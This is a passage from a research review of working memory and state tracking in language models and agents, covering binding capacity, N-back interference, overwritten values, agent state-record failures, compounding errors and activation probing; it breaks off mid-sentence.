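*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures how many bindings a model can recall from a simple list. Each prompt assigns a one-token "obligation" to each of $K$ entities, sometimes adds filler text, and then asks for one entity's obligation. The model is correct if it scores that obligation above the other 24 in the pool, so random guessing would succeed 4% of the time.

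Some models make mistakes even with a single pair, so Ravulapalli and Chadha compare each model with its own accuracy on one pair. If $p(K)$ is the accuracy with $K$ pairs and $b = 0.04$ is the guessing rate, the share of performance that remains is

$$r(K) = \frac{p(K) - b}{p(1) - b}$$

$K_{50}$ is the number of pairs at which $r(K)$ falls to one half. For example, a model that gets 94% right with one pair reaches its $K_{50}$ when accuracy falls to 49%.

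In 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, $K_{50}$ rose with the number of parameters $N$:

$$K_{50} = c\,N^{0.82}$$

By this measure, a model with ten times as many parameters can recall about 6.6 times as many pairs. The scaling exponent is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.25, partly because the 11 models come from only four families. The human figure of four items does not mark a limit for these models. A memory with four slots would have a $K_{50}$ of about 8, whereas the 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, an older open model, reached 38.

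An agent needs far more than half of its normal accuracy, however. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted each model's decline with the curve

$$r(K) = \frac{1}{1 + (K/K_{50})^{\beta}}$$

and found values of $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1.8. On this curve, a model with a $K_{50}$ of 20 and a $\beta$ of 1.5 keeps 95% of its performance only up to about three pairs.

They also tested a wider set of 30 models with up to 12 billion parameters, scoring each by a coarser measure, the smallest tested $K$ at which $r(K)$ is below one half. Scores ranged from 3 to 24, the highest the test could register. The median was 3 for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. Size made little difference in the older Pythia family, whose models scored between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

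These results suggest that the training recipe matters more than size, but the study of smaller models found no detectable effect of the recipe after controlling for size. Only three of its 11 models had a modern recipe, so it could easily have missed an effect. The two measurements of GPT-2 also conflict, since it scored 3 in the sweep but did too poorly on a single pair to qualify for the other study. A score of 3 means little, though, because a model that ignored the pairings and picked a random obligation from the prompt would be right half the time with two pairs and a third of the time with three.

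With eight pairs, adding 256 tokens of unrelated filler text lowered the accuracy of eight models from 27–96% to 10–31%. In the study of smaller models, the same amount of filler roughly halved the typical $K_{50}$ when measured against single-pair accuracy without filler, but hardly changed it when measured against single-pair accuracy with filler. Much of the loss in accuracy therefore seems to affect each pair regardless of how many others there are.

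Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that their task tests static recall. Nothing changes after the model has read the list, and the model doesn't have to act on what it recalls, so $K_{50}$ doesn't measure how well a model tracks a changing environment. Lists with more entities also contain more text, and the experiment did not hold length constant, so it is not a clean test of the prediction that accuracy falls with the number of entities. The results are some evidence against the idea that models swap neighbouring entities, because wrong answers belonged to an adjacent entity no more often than expected by chance.

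Accuracy alone can't show why recall fails. Suppose a model retains a pair with probability $s$, can access a retained pair with probability $a$, and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy is then

$$p = b + (1 - b)\,s\,a$$

An accuracy of 52% means $s \times a = 0.5$. The model may have retained half the pairs and accessed all of those, or retained every pair and accessed only half. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell which happened.

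### Two explanations for the same mistake

Most of the work on this question uses the N-back task, in which the letter $N$ places back is called the target. In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2023) gave the task to early chat models and concluded that ChatGPT's limit was similar to humans'. The sequences fit easily in the models' context, so lack of space could not explain the errors.

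Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, proposed that attention itself was the cause. They took the idea from a theory of human memory, according to which people run short of the attention needed to reach stored items despite interference, and not of storage. An attention head gives each earlier position $j$ a score $s_j$ and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

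$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The head then takes a weighted average of the values at those positions. If the letters next to the target score 1 point lower than the target, each gets 37% as much weight. On this precision account, a lure, which is a matching letter at the wrong distance, causes errors because it receives some of the head's attention.

On the interference account, attention finds the target, but the content of other letters mixes in and corrupts the decision. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this account. A range of pretrained models did worse as they had to remember more, and their answers were biased towards recent items. A transformer with only two layers can learn to do such tasks perfectly, so these errors are not inherent to the architecture. The pretrained models represented several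 items in an overlapping form, and their performance improved when the researchers suppressed information about the items' content.

A bias towards nearby items fits both accounts, though. To tell them apart, researchers need to know where attention goes when the model makes a mistake. If the precision account is right, attention should be off target on those trials, and sharpening it should reduce errors. If the interference account is right, attention should usually be on target, the activations should contain the information needed to answer correctly, and removing the competing content should reduce errors more than sharpening attention does.

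### Testing the two explanations

Gong tested these predictions in 15 pretrained models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each sequence had 24 letters and included four lures. The prompt showed three solved sequences, then the correct answers to all earlier letters in the current one, so that one mistake could not cause another.

Gong measured performance by sensitivity, which compares the hit rate $H$ with the false-alarm rate $F$:

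$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A $d'$ of 0 means the model can't tell matches from non-matches. The median $d'$ fell from 2.57 at $N = 1$ to 0.91 at $N = 4$ and 0.52 at $N = 6$. For a model that favours neither answer, this means accuracy falls from 90% to 68% and then 60%. In 2-back, the models typically answered "match" to 79% of lures right next to the target's position, but to only 4% of other non-matches.

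Gong used activation patching to identify the attention heads that contribute most to the answer and recorded where the top five attended. When a model missed a true match, these heads usually attended to the target at least as much as to its neighbours. They were off target in only 16% of misses at $N = 2$, 7% at $N = 3$ and 8% at $N = 4$. In many of the other misses, the heads attended to the right place but their output already favoured the wrong answer. In the rest, their output favoured the right answer, but later layers lost it.

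False alarms on lures seem to fit the precision account better. In 91% to 96% of them, the attention heads attended more to a neighbouring line, usually the lure's, than to the target. But these heads attend to earlier copies of the current letter, and on a lure trial the copy is at the lure. Attending to it is a mistake only if the model lacks information about how far back the copy is.

Gong therefore trained linear probes on the residual stream at the current letter to tell matches from lures. At the best layer, the probes had a median AUROC of 1.00 at $N = 2$ and 0.98 at $N = 3$. The models' preference for "match" over "no match" separated the same cases with an AUROC of only 0.63 at $N = 2$ and 0.58 at $N = 3$. The probes also correctly classified 95% of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches at $N = 2$, and 86% at $N = 3$. The models encoded where the letter was but made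 little use of that information in their answers.

To test causes, Gong changed the models' activations. One intervention made the three most important heads attend more sharply. Another weakened the information about which letter each non-target item was, while leaving its position alone. With 20 possible letters, this information lies along 19 directions in the residual stream. If these directions are the columns of $U$, the activations for an earlier item are $h$ and the average over all letters is $\mu$, the new activations are

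$$h' = h - \alpha\,U U^\top (h - \mu)$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 removes half of the letter information. The table shows the median effect of each change.

| Change to the model | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the letter information from non-target items | +0.60 |
| Remove half along random directions instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter information instead | −1.54 |
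| Disable the ten most important heads | −0.93 |
| Disable ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |

Weakening the competing letters helped in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and $N$. At $N = 2$ and 3, it reduced the median false-alarm rate from 23% to 9% and hardly changed the hit rate.

A simple formula explains why this works so much better than sharpening. Let $S$ be the difference that a real match makes to the model's decision, and $B$ the difference that the other letters make. $B$ is negative because lures push non-matches towards "match". The other letters also add random variation $\sigma_D$, on top of noise $\sigma_z$ from elsewhere. After removing a fraction $\alpha$ of their content,

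$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)B}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

With $S = 3$, $B = -1$ and both kinds of variation equal to 1, removing half of the competing content raises $d'$ from 1.41 to 2.24. Sharpening one head removes only the competing content that this head lets through, while other heads still pass on the rest. The formula doesn't fully explain the results, because it predicts that removing all of the content should raise $d'$ even more, but complete removal in the experiment raised it by a median of only 0.46.

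The evidence on attention is weaker for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B. Its main heads were off target in 68% of misses at $N = 2$ and 51% at $N = 3$. Larger models may spread the task over more heads, so that the top five reveal less about what the model is doing. The other evidence is still strong. Probes separated matches from lures almost perfectly in this model too, and weakening the competing letters raised its $d'$ at $N = 3$ from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than the 2.42 it scored at $N = 2$ without the intervention.

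The precision account does apply to the very small transformers for which Gong and Zhang first proposed it, which have one attention layer. Such a model outputs a weighted average of letters. With fixed weights, that average can't show whether two particular letters are the same, so the model can detect a match only through changes in where it attends. A model with a second layer can copy the target letter to the current position and compare it directly with the current letter. When Gong trained two-layer models with a suitable way of encoding position, the decline with $N$ disappeared.

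None of this provides a ready fix, because someone has to know which item is the target before weakening the others. But errors of this type are a good case for a monitor. Suppose an agent should check the second-to-last test run but relies on the third-to-last. If the N-back findings carry over to agents, a probe trained to read how far back a result came from could reveal the mistake before the agent acts on it.

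### Values that have changed many times

The competing items in N-back are different letters in a list, whereas those in an agent's context are more often outdated values of the same setting.

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave each model a stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", with updates to different keys mixed together. They then asked the model for the latest value of every key. As the number of updates per key rose from 3 to 400, each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same amount. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same key.

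The prompts also grew longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a constant length and found the same kind of decline. Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment lacks this control. Telling the models to forget or ignore earlier values barely helped. In people, by contrast, the harm from earlier values levels off, which Wang and Sun attribute to an ability to break outdated links before forming new ones.

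Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, repeated the test on 39 models, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked for either the first or the latest value of each key. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per key to 3% with 300. But accuracy on the first value stayed near 96% up to 50 values per key, and was still 25% at 300.

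Of the wrong answers about the latest value, 56% were earlier values of the right key, and most of the others contained no value. Fewer than 1% were values of a different key. These results strongly support the prediction that stale values survive updates, but not the prediction that models swap attributes between entities. However, the keys were categories as different as "visual art" and "programming language", so swaps were less likely than they would be between two backup files with similar names.

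Models differed enormously. Chattaraj and Raj summarize each one by the area under its accuracy curve:

$$\text{score} = \int_{N=3}^{300} A(N)\; d\big(\log_{10}(N+1)\big)$$

Here $A(N)$ is the percentage of latest values that the model gets right when each key has had $N$ values. A perfect model would score about 188. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170, GPT-5 scored 99 and o1, an early reasoning model, scored 22. The o1 result is odd. A model would score about 22 if it got every latest value right at three values per key and none right from ten onwards, yet o1 recalled first values perfectly even at 300 values per key. Such a sudden collapse may have a different cause from the gradual decline in other models, such as a failure to produce answers in the expected form.

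The two studies disagree about model size. Wang and Sun found that larger models resist old values better, while Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relationship. The second result depends on rough guesses about the parameter counts of commercial models, which list GPT-5 and the much cheaper GPT-5-nano at the same 2.5 trillion. Both studies found that a longer context window doesn't help.

*Learning to Forget* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In standard attention, every earlier entry takes part in the calculation and nothing switches off an entry that is out of date, so stale values can drown out the current one by sheer number. Gong's analysis of attention shows how fast the problem grows. If each of $K$ competing entries scores at least $\Delta$ below the right one, the right one receives a weight of at least

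$$\frac{1}{1 + K e^{-\Delta}}$$

The right entry needs a lead of 2.9 points over two stale values, or 7.9 points over 299, to guarantee it 90% of the weight. This lead grows with the logarithm of the number of stale values, which resembles the decline that Wang and Sun measured. Nobody has confirmed this explanation by examining attention during the task, as Gong did for N-back. The cause could again be interference after the model has found the right entry.

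This risk is small for the migration agent's backup, because the backup's status has changed only once. It is greater for a setting that the agent has adjusted dozens of times while debugging.

### What carries over to frontier models

Much of this evidence comes from small or older models, and newer ones do far better on short memory tests. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models were nearly perfect on all ten, which included N-back up to $N = 3$ and a task with changing facts, such as "Alice moved to Boston". All the models recalled lists of 20 digits, while people recalled 6.88 digits on average.

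Even Qwen3-8B did this well, although it is smaller than the Qwen2.5-14B model that struggled in Gong's experiment. The two studies used different prompts and scoring methods, and Gong tested pretrained models that had to answer immediately with a single token. Still, not all newer models show the steep decline at two or three items back.

Wang and colleagues made models forget at rates closer to people's by having them answer only from four short notes they had kept. The models then tended to cut lists of digits short, which people rarely do. An agent whose harness compacts its history is similarly limited, so it may do worse on facts from before the compaction than these near-perfect scores suggest.

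Models have more trouble when they must rearrange or select information. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a battery of psychological tests on six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models repeated 50 digits almost without error, but their accuracy in reversing 15 digits ranged from 0% to 83%. People can typically reverse about five digits.

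The same models did worse than people on tests of control. In one, they had to respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the letters around it. When the surrounding letters called for the opposite response, accuracy was between 40% and 60%, compared with at least 93% for people. Written reasoning largely solved this problem, raising a Llama model's accuracy from 47% to 91%. It helped much less in a card-sorting task in which the rule changed without warning. The best open model in the main comparison sorted 52% of the cards correctly, compared with 77% for healthy adults. The models mostly failed to work out the rule in the first place. Few of the errors came from sticking to the previous rule, so stale information was not the main problem.

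Reversing a list of digits may still be difficult for some frontier models. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 models were almost perfect at repeating digits in order, but their scores fell sharply when they had to reverse them. But Wang and colleagues found nearly perfect scores on reversal as well. The difference might be due to list length, the choice of models or the amount of reasoning allowed.

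Chattaraj and Raj ran the most recent broad test of how models handle overwritten values, and the newest models they tested were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 lost little accuracy. Newer models also did well on the part of StateBench in which a new value simply replaces an old one. Old values therefore probably interfere less with the best models than they used to, but it is unknown how these models would do with hundreds of updates per key.

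The evidence from inside models comes from much smaller ones. Ravulapalli and Chadha's scaling law covers models with up to 3 billion parameters, and Gong's probes and interventions go up to 14 billion. We don't yet know whether a frontier model that outputs a stale value also represents the current one, and for closed models only the provider can find out. A provider could collect agent runs in which a setting changed many times and the model used an old value, then test whether a probe on the model's activations can still recover the current one.

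## How state tracking breaks down in long agent tasks

In most of the tests described so far, a model answers only one question about a state. An agent has to keep acting, and its earlier mistakes may stay in its context. To find out when agents lose track of the state, researchers need to know the true state of the environment at every step.

### Agents in simulated worlds

Song and Cai (2026) built three such environments for *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*. In GraphNav, the agent moves through rooms whose doors may depend on keys and switches. In ToolDAG, it calls tools that need the outputs of earlier calls. In StatefulPuzzle, it moves objects between rooms, containers and slots in a required order.

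The experiments varied two loads on the agent, state size and state dependency. State size is roughly the number of things the agent has to track, such as rooms and objects. State dependency is the number of conditions that link each action to the current state.

At each step, the agent makes three calls to the same language model. The Planner reads a written record of the world, chooses an action, and lists the preconditions and effects it expects. After the simulator runs the action, the Updater produces a new record, adding what the agent just observed and removing stale facts. The other call, Self-Diag, judges whether the action was valid, but it can't block the action or change the record. Song and Cai could then compare the record with the simulator's true state.

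Song and Cai ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 16 combinations of the two loads, 100 times each, with a limit of 40 steps. In StatefulPuzzle, it always succeeded with a state size of 5 and never with 20 or more. In a finer scan at the lowest dependency, success dropped at a state size of about 14. The drop came at about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o mini handled larger states than the larger GPT-4o, which doesn't fit their claim that stronger models reach the boundary later.

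Song and Cai compare the drop to water that warms steadily and then boils. The drop is steeper than a simple accumulation of errors would produce. If every tracked item had the same independent chance of ruining a run, and half of the runs succeeded at 14 items, then 78% would succeed at 5 items and 37% at 20. Haiku actually succeeded in 100% of runs at 5 items and 0% at 20.

However, the choice of environment may exaggerate the effect. Song and Cai picked StatefulPuzzle for their main tests because success had fallen steeply in pilot runs. Larger puzzles may also take more moves, so some runs could have failed because they reached the 40-step limit.

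### The record fails before the action

Song and Cai also measured which failed first, the record or the actions. With $\rho_t$ for the agreement between the record and the true state at step $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the record fails at the first step where its average agreement over the last $h$ steps is below one half:

$$\tau_W = \min\Big\{t : \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\rho_{t-j} < \frac{1}{2}\Big\}$$

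The actions fail at $\tau_A$, the first step at which the agent tries something the true state doesn't allow. Each row of the table covers between 61 and 88 runs that were near the boundary and had both failures. The last four columns show the average agreement between the record and the true state.

| Simulator and model | Record failed first | 3 steps before invalid action | 2 steps before | 1 step before | At invalid action |
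|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulPuzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 84% | 68% | 51% | 39% |
| StatefulPuzzle, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 88% | 73% | 57% | 44% |
| GraphNav, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 81% | 66% | 52% | 41% |
| GraphNav, GPT-4o mini | 71% | 86% | 72% | 58% | 46% |
| ToolDAG, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 79% | 63% | 49% | 37% |
| ToolDAG, GPT-4o mini | 73% | 84% | 69% | 54% | 42% |

The median lead was two steps in every row. In most of the remaining runs, the record and the actions failed at the same step. The actions failed first in at most 3% of runs.

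The design makes this order likely because the Planner chooses its actions from the record. The Planner could still have made invalid moves from an accurate record, but it rarely did, so these agents had more trouble keeping the record accurate than choosing valid actions from it.

Two steps of warning would be valuable to a monitor, but Song and Cai could detect the failure only because the simulator gave them the true state. A monitor on a real server would have to get that state by checking the server. They also read a written state, not activations, so we can't tell whether the model represented the correct facts internally while the record was wrong. Their models were small or already old in 2026, so a state size of 14 is not a limit for current frontier models.

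### Does state tracking predict performance with tools?

If agents fail because they lose track of the state, models that track state better should also be better agents. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this link in 18 models using *WMIP*, a test first released in March 2026 as WMF-AM. A typical question gives three people's scores, lists three to seven gains, losses and transfers, and asks for one person's final score. The model must answer with only a number, using at most 16 tokens.

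The models got 31.7% of these questions right, compared with 84.9% for a single sum. With 100 updates, accuracy was 0.8%. When Hou and colleagues allowed the models 512 tokens and told them to write out their steps, accuracy on the original questions rose to 88.0%.

Some of the low scores come from the token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero because it ran out of tokens on every question, but it got all 60 right with the larger limit. Other models did lose track. Llama 3.3 70B scored 53 out of 60 when none of the updates affected the people in the question, but only 4 out of 60 when they did.

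Hou and colleagues then compared the scores with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of how well models use tools. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which counts the pairs of models that two tests rank in the same order, $C$, and in opposite orders, $D$. Ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The rankings of models by state tracking and by overall leaderboard score agreed on about 72% of pairs of models ($\tau$ = 0.45), compared with about 86% for single sums ($\tau$ = 0.72). State tracking was slightly ahead when the four models that usually ran out of tokens were excluded, but both differences were within the margin of error. Models that track state well therefore tend to use tools well, but there is no evidence that state tracking is a better predictor than simple arithmetic.

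### Errors that lead to more errors

Even a low error rate adds up over a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple model in which each step succeeds with probability $p$ and a single error ruins the task. The number of steps an agent can complete with success rate $s$ is then

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can manage 693.

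Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step also falls as a task goes on. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free after 15 turns.

One possible cause is the growing context, and another is the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, the largest open models were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell, and larger models were no less affected than smaller ones. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to produce likely continuations,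 since a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the tested Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' written reasoning did not refer to those answers. For models that don't reason first, deleting the history helped, but telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

When a value in an agent's state is wrong, the agent may keep building on it. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time and number each answer. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the number in one of the model's past answers by 10. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When each later message began with the true count, the model returned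 to it within two steps.

The counter also failed in every run when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, although the model still processed the records about as well as before. In a later experiment with irrelevant text, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder and in none of the runs with a reminder.

Errors also accumulate in more realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to classify 6,967 mistakes from failed runs of software and computer-use tasks. In the first third of a run, 58% of the mistakes were new and the rest followed from earlier ones. In the last third, 39% were new. The agents often failed to notice the original mistake, or noticed it without undoing it. Since the analysis covers only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents recover.

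### Doing a finished step again

An agent can also have a correct record and still act as if something hadn't happened. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) studied agents that repeat completed work. The agent manages a purchasing project with steps such as obtaining an insurance certificate. Over 44 turns, the user requests steps out of order, cancels one and changes some prerequisites. The agent performs a step by writing a line with the step's code and the order number from the request.

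Each project has two trap turns, in which the user mentions a finished step again with a new order number but doesn't ask the agent to redo it. Under the instructions, each step happens only once, so the agent should reply that the step is already done. A project counts as a success only if the agent handles every request correctly.

Zhang and colleagues gave the agent the state of the project in four ways. In the first, the agent received only the conversation. In the second, it also received an accurate checklist. In the third, it received an instruction for the current turn, such as "already done". The fourth added a gate that refused any action that contradicted the state. The table shows success rates for projects with ten steps.

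| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction for the turn | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Instruction and gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

To see why the agents repeated steps, Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 trap turns with Qwen3-235B, changing one thing at a time. With nothing changed, the model repeated the finished step in 21% of replies. Placing an accurate checklist next to the request cut the rate to 10%, but placing it in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) had no effect. An instruction not to redo the step cut the rate to 1%. Deleting the model's own earlier reply about the step raised the rate to 79%.

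In 42 of the 52 repetitions examined, the model never mentioned that the step was already done. It confirmed that the prerequisites were met and went ahead. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models collect facts when the text calls for them. The request prompts the model to check the prerequisites, but not whether the work is still needed.

The smaller Qwen3.6-35B repeated the step in 47% of replies, but often for a different reason. In 58 of 103 cases, it first wrote that the step was done, then wrote the line that counts as doing it again. When the agents had to call a real tool instead of writing a line, the rate fell to 2% for this model and 9% for Qwen3-235B. The figures from the text version therefore overstate how often a working agent would repeat a step.

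The number of steps made little difference. Given only the conversation, Qwen3-235B succeeded in between 34% and 50% of projects, whether they had 5 steps or 18. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of turns constant, and each request was about one step, whereas Song and Cai's Updater had to produce the whole state every time. The sudden drop in Song and Cai's experiment may therefore come from having to maintain a complete record rather than from the number of things in the environment.

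### Summaries and records

A harness usually compacts an agent's history only when the context is nearly full. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes doing this after every stretch of reasoning, so that the context never grows long enough to cause trouble.

*State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) compared small and mid-sized open models working from their full history with the same models working from a summary. The model rewrote the summary at each step and was instructed to use at most 25 tokens. Summaries worked well in Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, because the player only needs to know where the disks are now. Switching from full history to summaries raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score there from 0.81 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a task about opening doors, the same switch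 lowered its score from 0.80 to 0.40, though over only ten runs.

To measure how much errors in the models' own summaries lowered their scores, Wong and colleagues also gave the models perfect summaries taken directly from the puzzle. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.35 with the full history, 0.49 with its own summaries and 0.57 with perfect ones. The smallest model scored zero even with perfect summaries, so it couldn't make use of an accurate state.

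Some summaries were false. In one kind of error, the summary listed an object as picked up when the agent hadn't picked it up, so the agent concluded that the task was finished and stopped early.

Performance also depends on the format of the state. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 on Tower of Hanoi when ordinary sentences described the pegs, but 0.27 with a code-like format and 0.22 with a grid of numbers. Some models misread the grid by treating −1, which marked an empty space, as a disk. Ordinary sentences were the safest choice, although DeepSeek-R1-14B did slightly better with the code-like format.

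Having the agent write the record itself may also help. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B succeeded in 70% of ten-step projects when it kept its own list of finished and cancelled steps, which nobody checked for errors, and in 55% when it was given an accurate checklist. This agrees with the trap-turn experiment, in which deleting the model's own reply did the most damage.

Earlier evidence that records help comes from coding agents. *RefactorBench* tested agents on 100 tasks that each required changes to several files, and found that the agents lost track of their past actions. Giving an agent a representation of the state improved its results by 43.9%.

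A record that controls what the agent may do has to be correct. When Zhang and colleagues introduced errors into the gate's state, success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per project, and to 41% with 1.9. The software behind the gate can also misidentify steps. When another model reworded the user's requests, the software sometimes confused two similar steps and reported unfinished work as done. Success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%, while agents that had only the conversation did no worse with the reworded requests.

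### How agents complete long tasks anyway

Despite these problems, agents are completing much longer tasks than before. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at abilities relevant to AI research, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results. The update adds much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

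*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A time horizon also says little about how an agent performs when failure is unacceptable. On Sinha and colleagues' simple model, the task length for 99% success is a small fraction of the length for 50%:

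$$\frac{H_{0.99}}{H_{0.5}} = \frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.0145$$

For a 10-hour horizon, this is about nine minutes. Real agents don't follow the model exactly, because they repair some of their mistakes, but the gap is probably large.

Agents probably manage long tasks with imperfect tracking largely by repairing their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps, and tests catch 90% of these errors in time for the agent to fix them. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, so the number of steps the agent can complete with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 to 693, even though its memory hasn't improved.

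Software work makes such repairs easy. The files on disk hold the current state of the program, so an agent that is unsure what a function does can open the file again. When the code is wrong, a failed test often reveals the error and roughly where it is. This outside information matters because models don't reliably improve their reasoning using only their own judgement, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks. Agents can also reason in writing before they act, which raised accuracy in Hou and colleagues' test and stopped earlier errors from spreading in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

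If this explanation is right, agents should do worse when they can't check their work. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Training could also explain this difference, because developers can reward a model automatically only when software can check the answer.

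Tests and re-reading protect an agent only from errors it can detect and undo. The migration agent can test the new table thoroughly before it drops the old one, and every test may pass even though the backup is gone.

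## What agents represent and whether they act on it

The migration agent might drop the old table even though its model represents the backup as deleted. Researchers have begun to measure how common such errors are, mostly in small games where they know the true state and the best action at every step.

### A map of the maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids drawn in text. The agent saw the whole grid at every step and had to reach a goal square in as few moves as possible. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from open floors to full mazes.

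The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt and again after its reasoning, just before it named a move. A probe took these activations and the coordinates of one square and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produces a map.

On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe got 39% of squares right, while a small neural network got 76%. The network's success is weaker evidence about what the language model represents than a linear probe's success would be. The network usually found the agent and the goal but marked several neighbouring squares as well, and it often missed walls. Its best guess for either position was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids. After the language model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% to 60%.

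To see whether the agent acted on its map, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the agent often erred because its map was wrong.

This figure is hard to interpret, though. Depending on grid size, 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real maze. In those cases the model evidently had better information than the probe recovered. A wrong move can also match an inaccurate map by luck, since there are only four moves and open grids often have two best ones.

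The researchers also tried to decode the agent's next ten moves from its activations. Their decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it. The earlier activations were better for predicting the next five moves together, and the decoder got 7.3% of those sequences right, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning seems to replace general information about the maze and the route with information about the next step. A monitor that reads activations just before a command may therefore recover less information about the state than one that reads them at the end of the prompt.

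Some mistakes had little to do with the map. When the maze contained a useless key, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Keys usually matter in games, so the model may have learned from its training text to collect them.

In these mazes the agent never has to remember anything. When Arghal and colleagues hid the unexplored parts of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and returned to known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also returned to dead ends. The migration agent's task is more like the partly hidden maze, because the agent can't see the whole server at once.

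### Estimating what the agent wants

Researchers also need to estimate what the agent is trying to reach so they can tell a wrong map from a wrong goal. Okcu and colleagues did this for the same model in their key-and-door game. A state in this game consists of the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. The 9-by-9 grid allows 142 such states. The researchers trained a probe for each of the three parts, multiplied the three probabilities for every state, and rescaled the products to add up to 1. This gives a decoded belief $q(s)$, the probability of each state $s$ according to the probes.

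They inferred the agent's values from its moves, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that the agent tends to move to states it values. If action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $T(s,a)$, and $g$ is the value of a state, the probability of the action is

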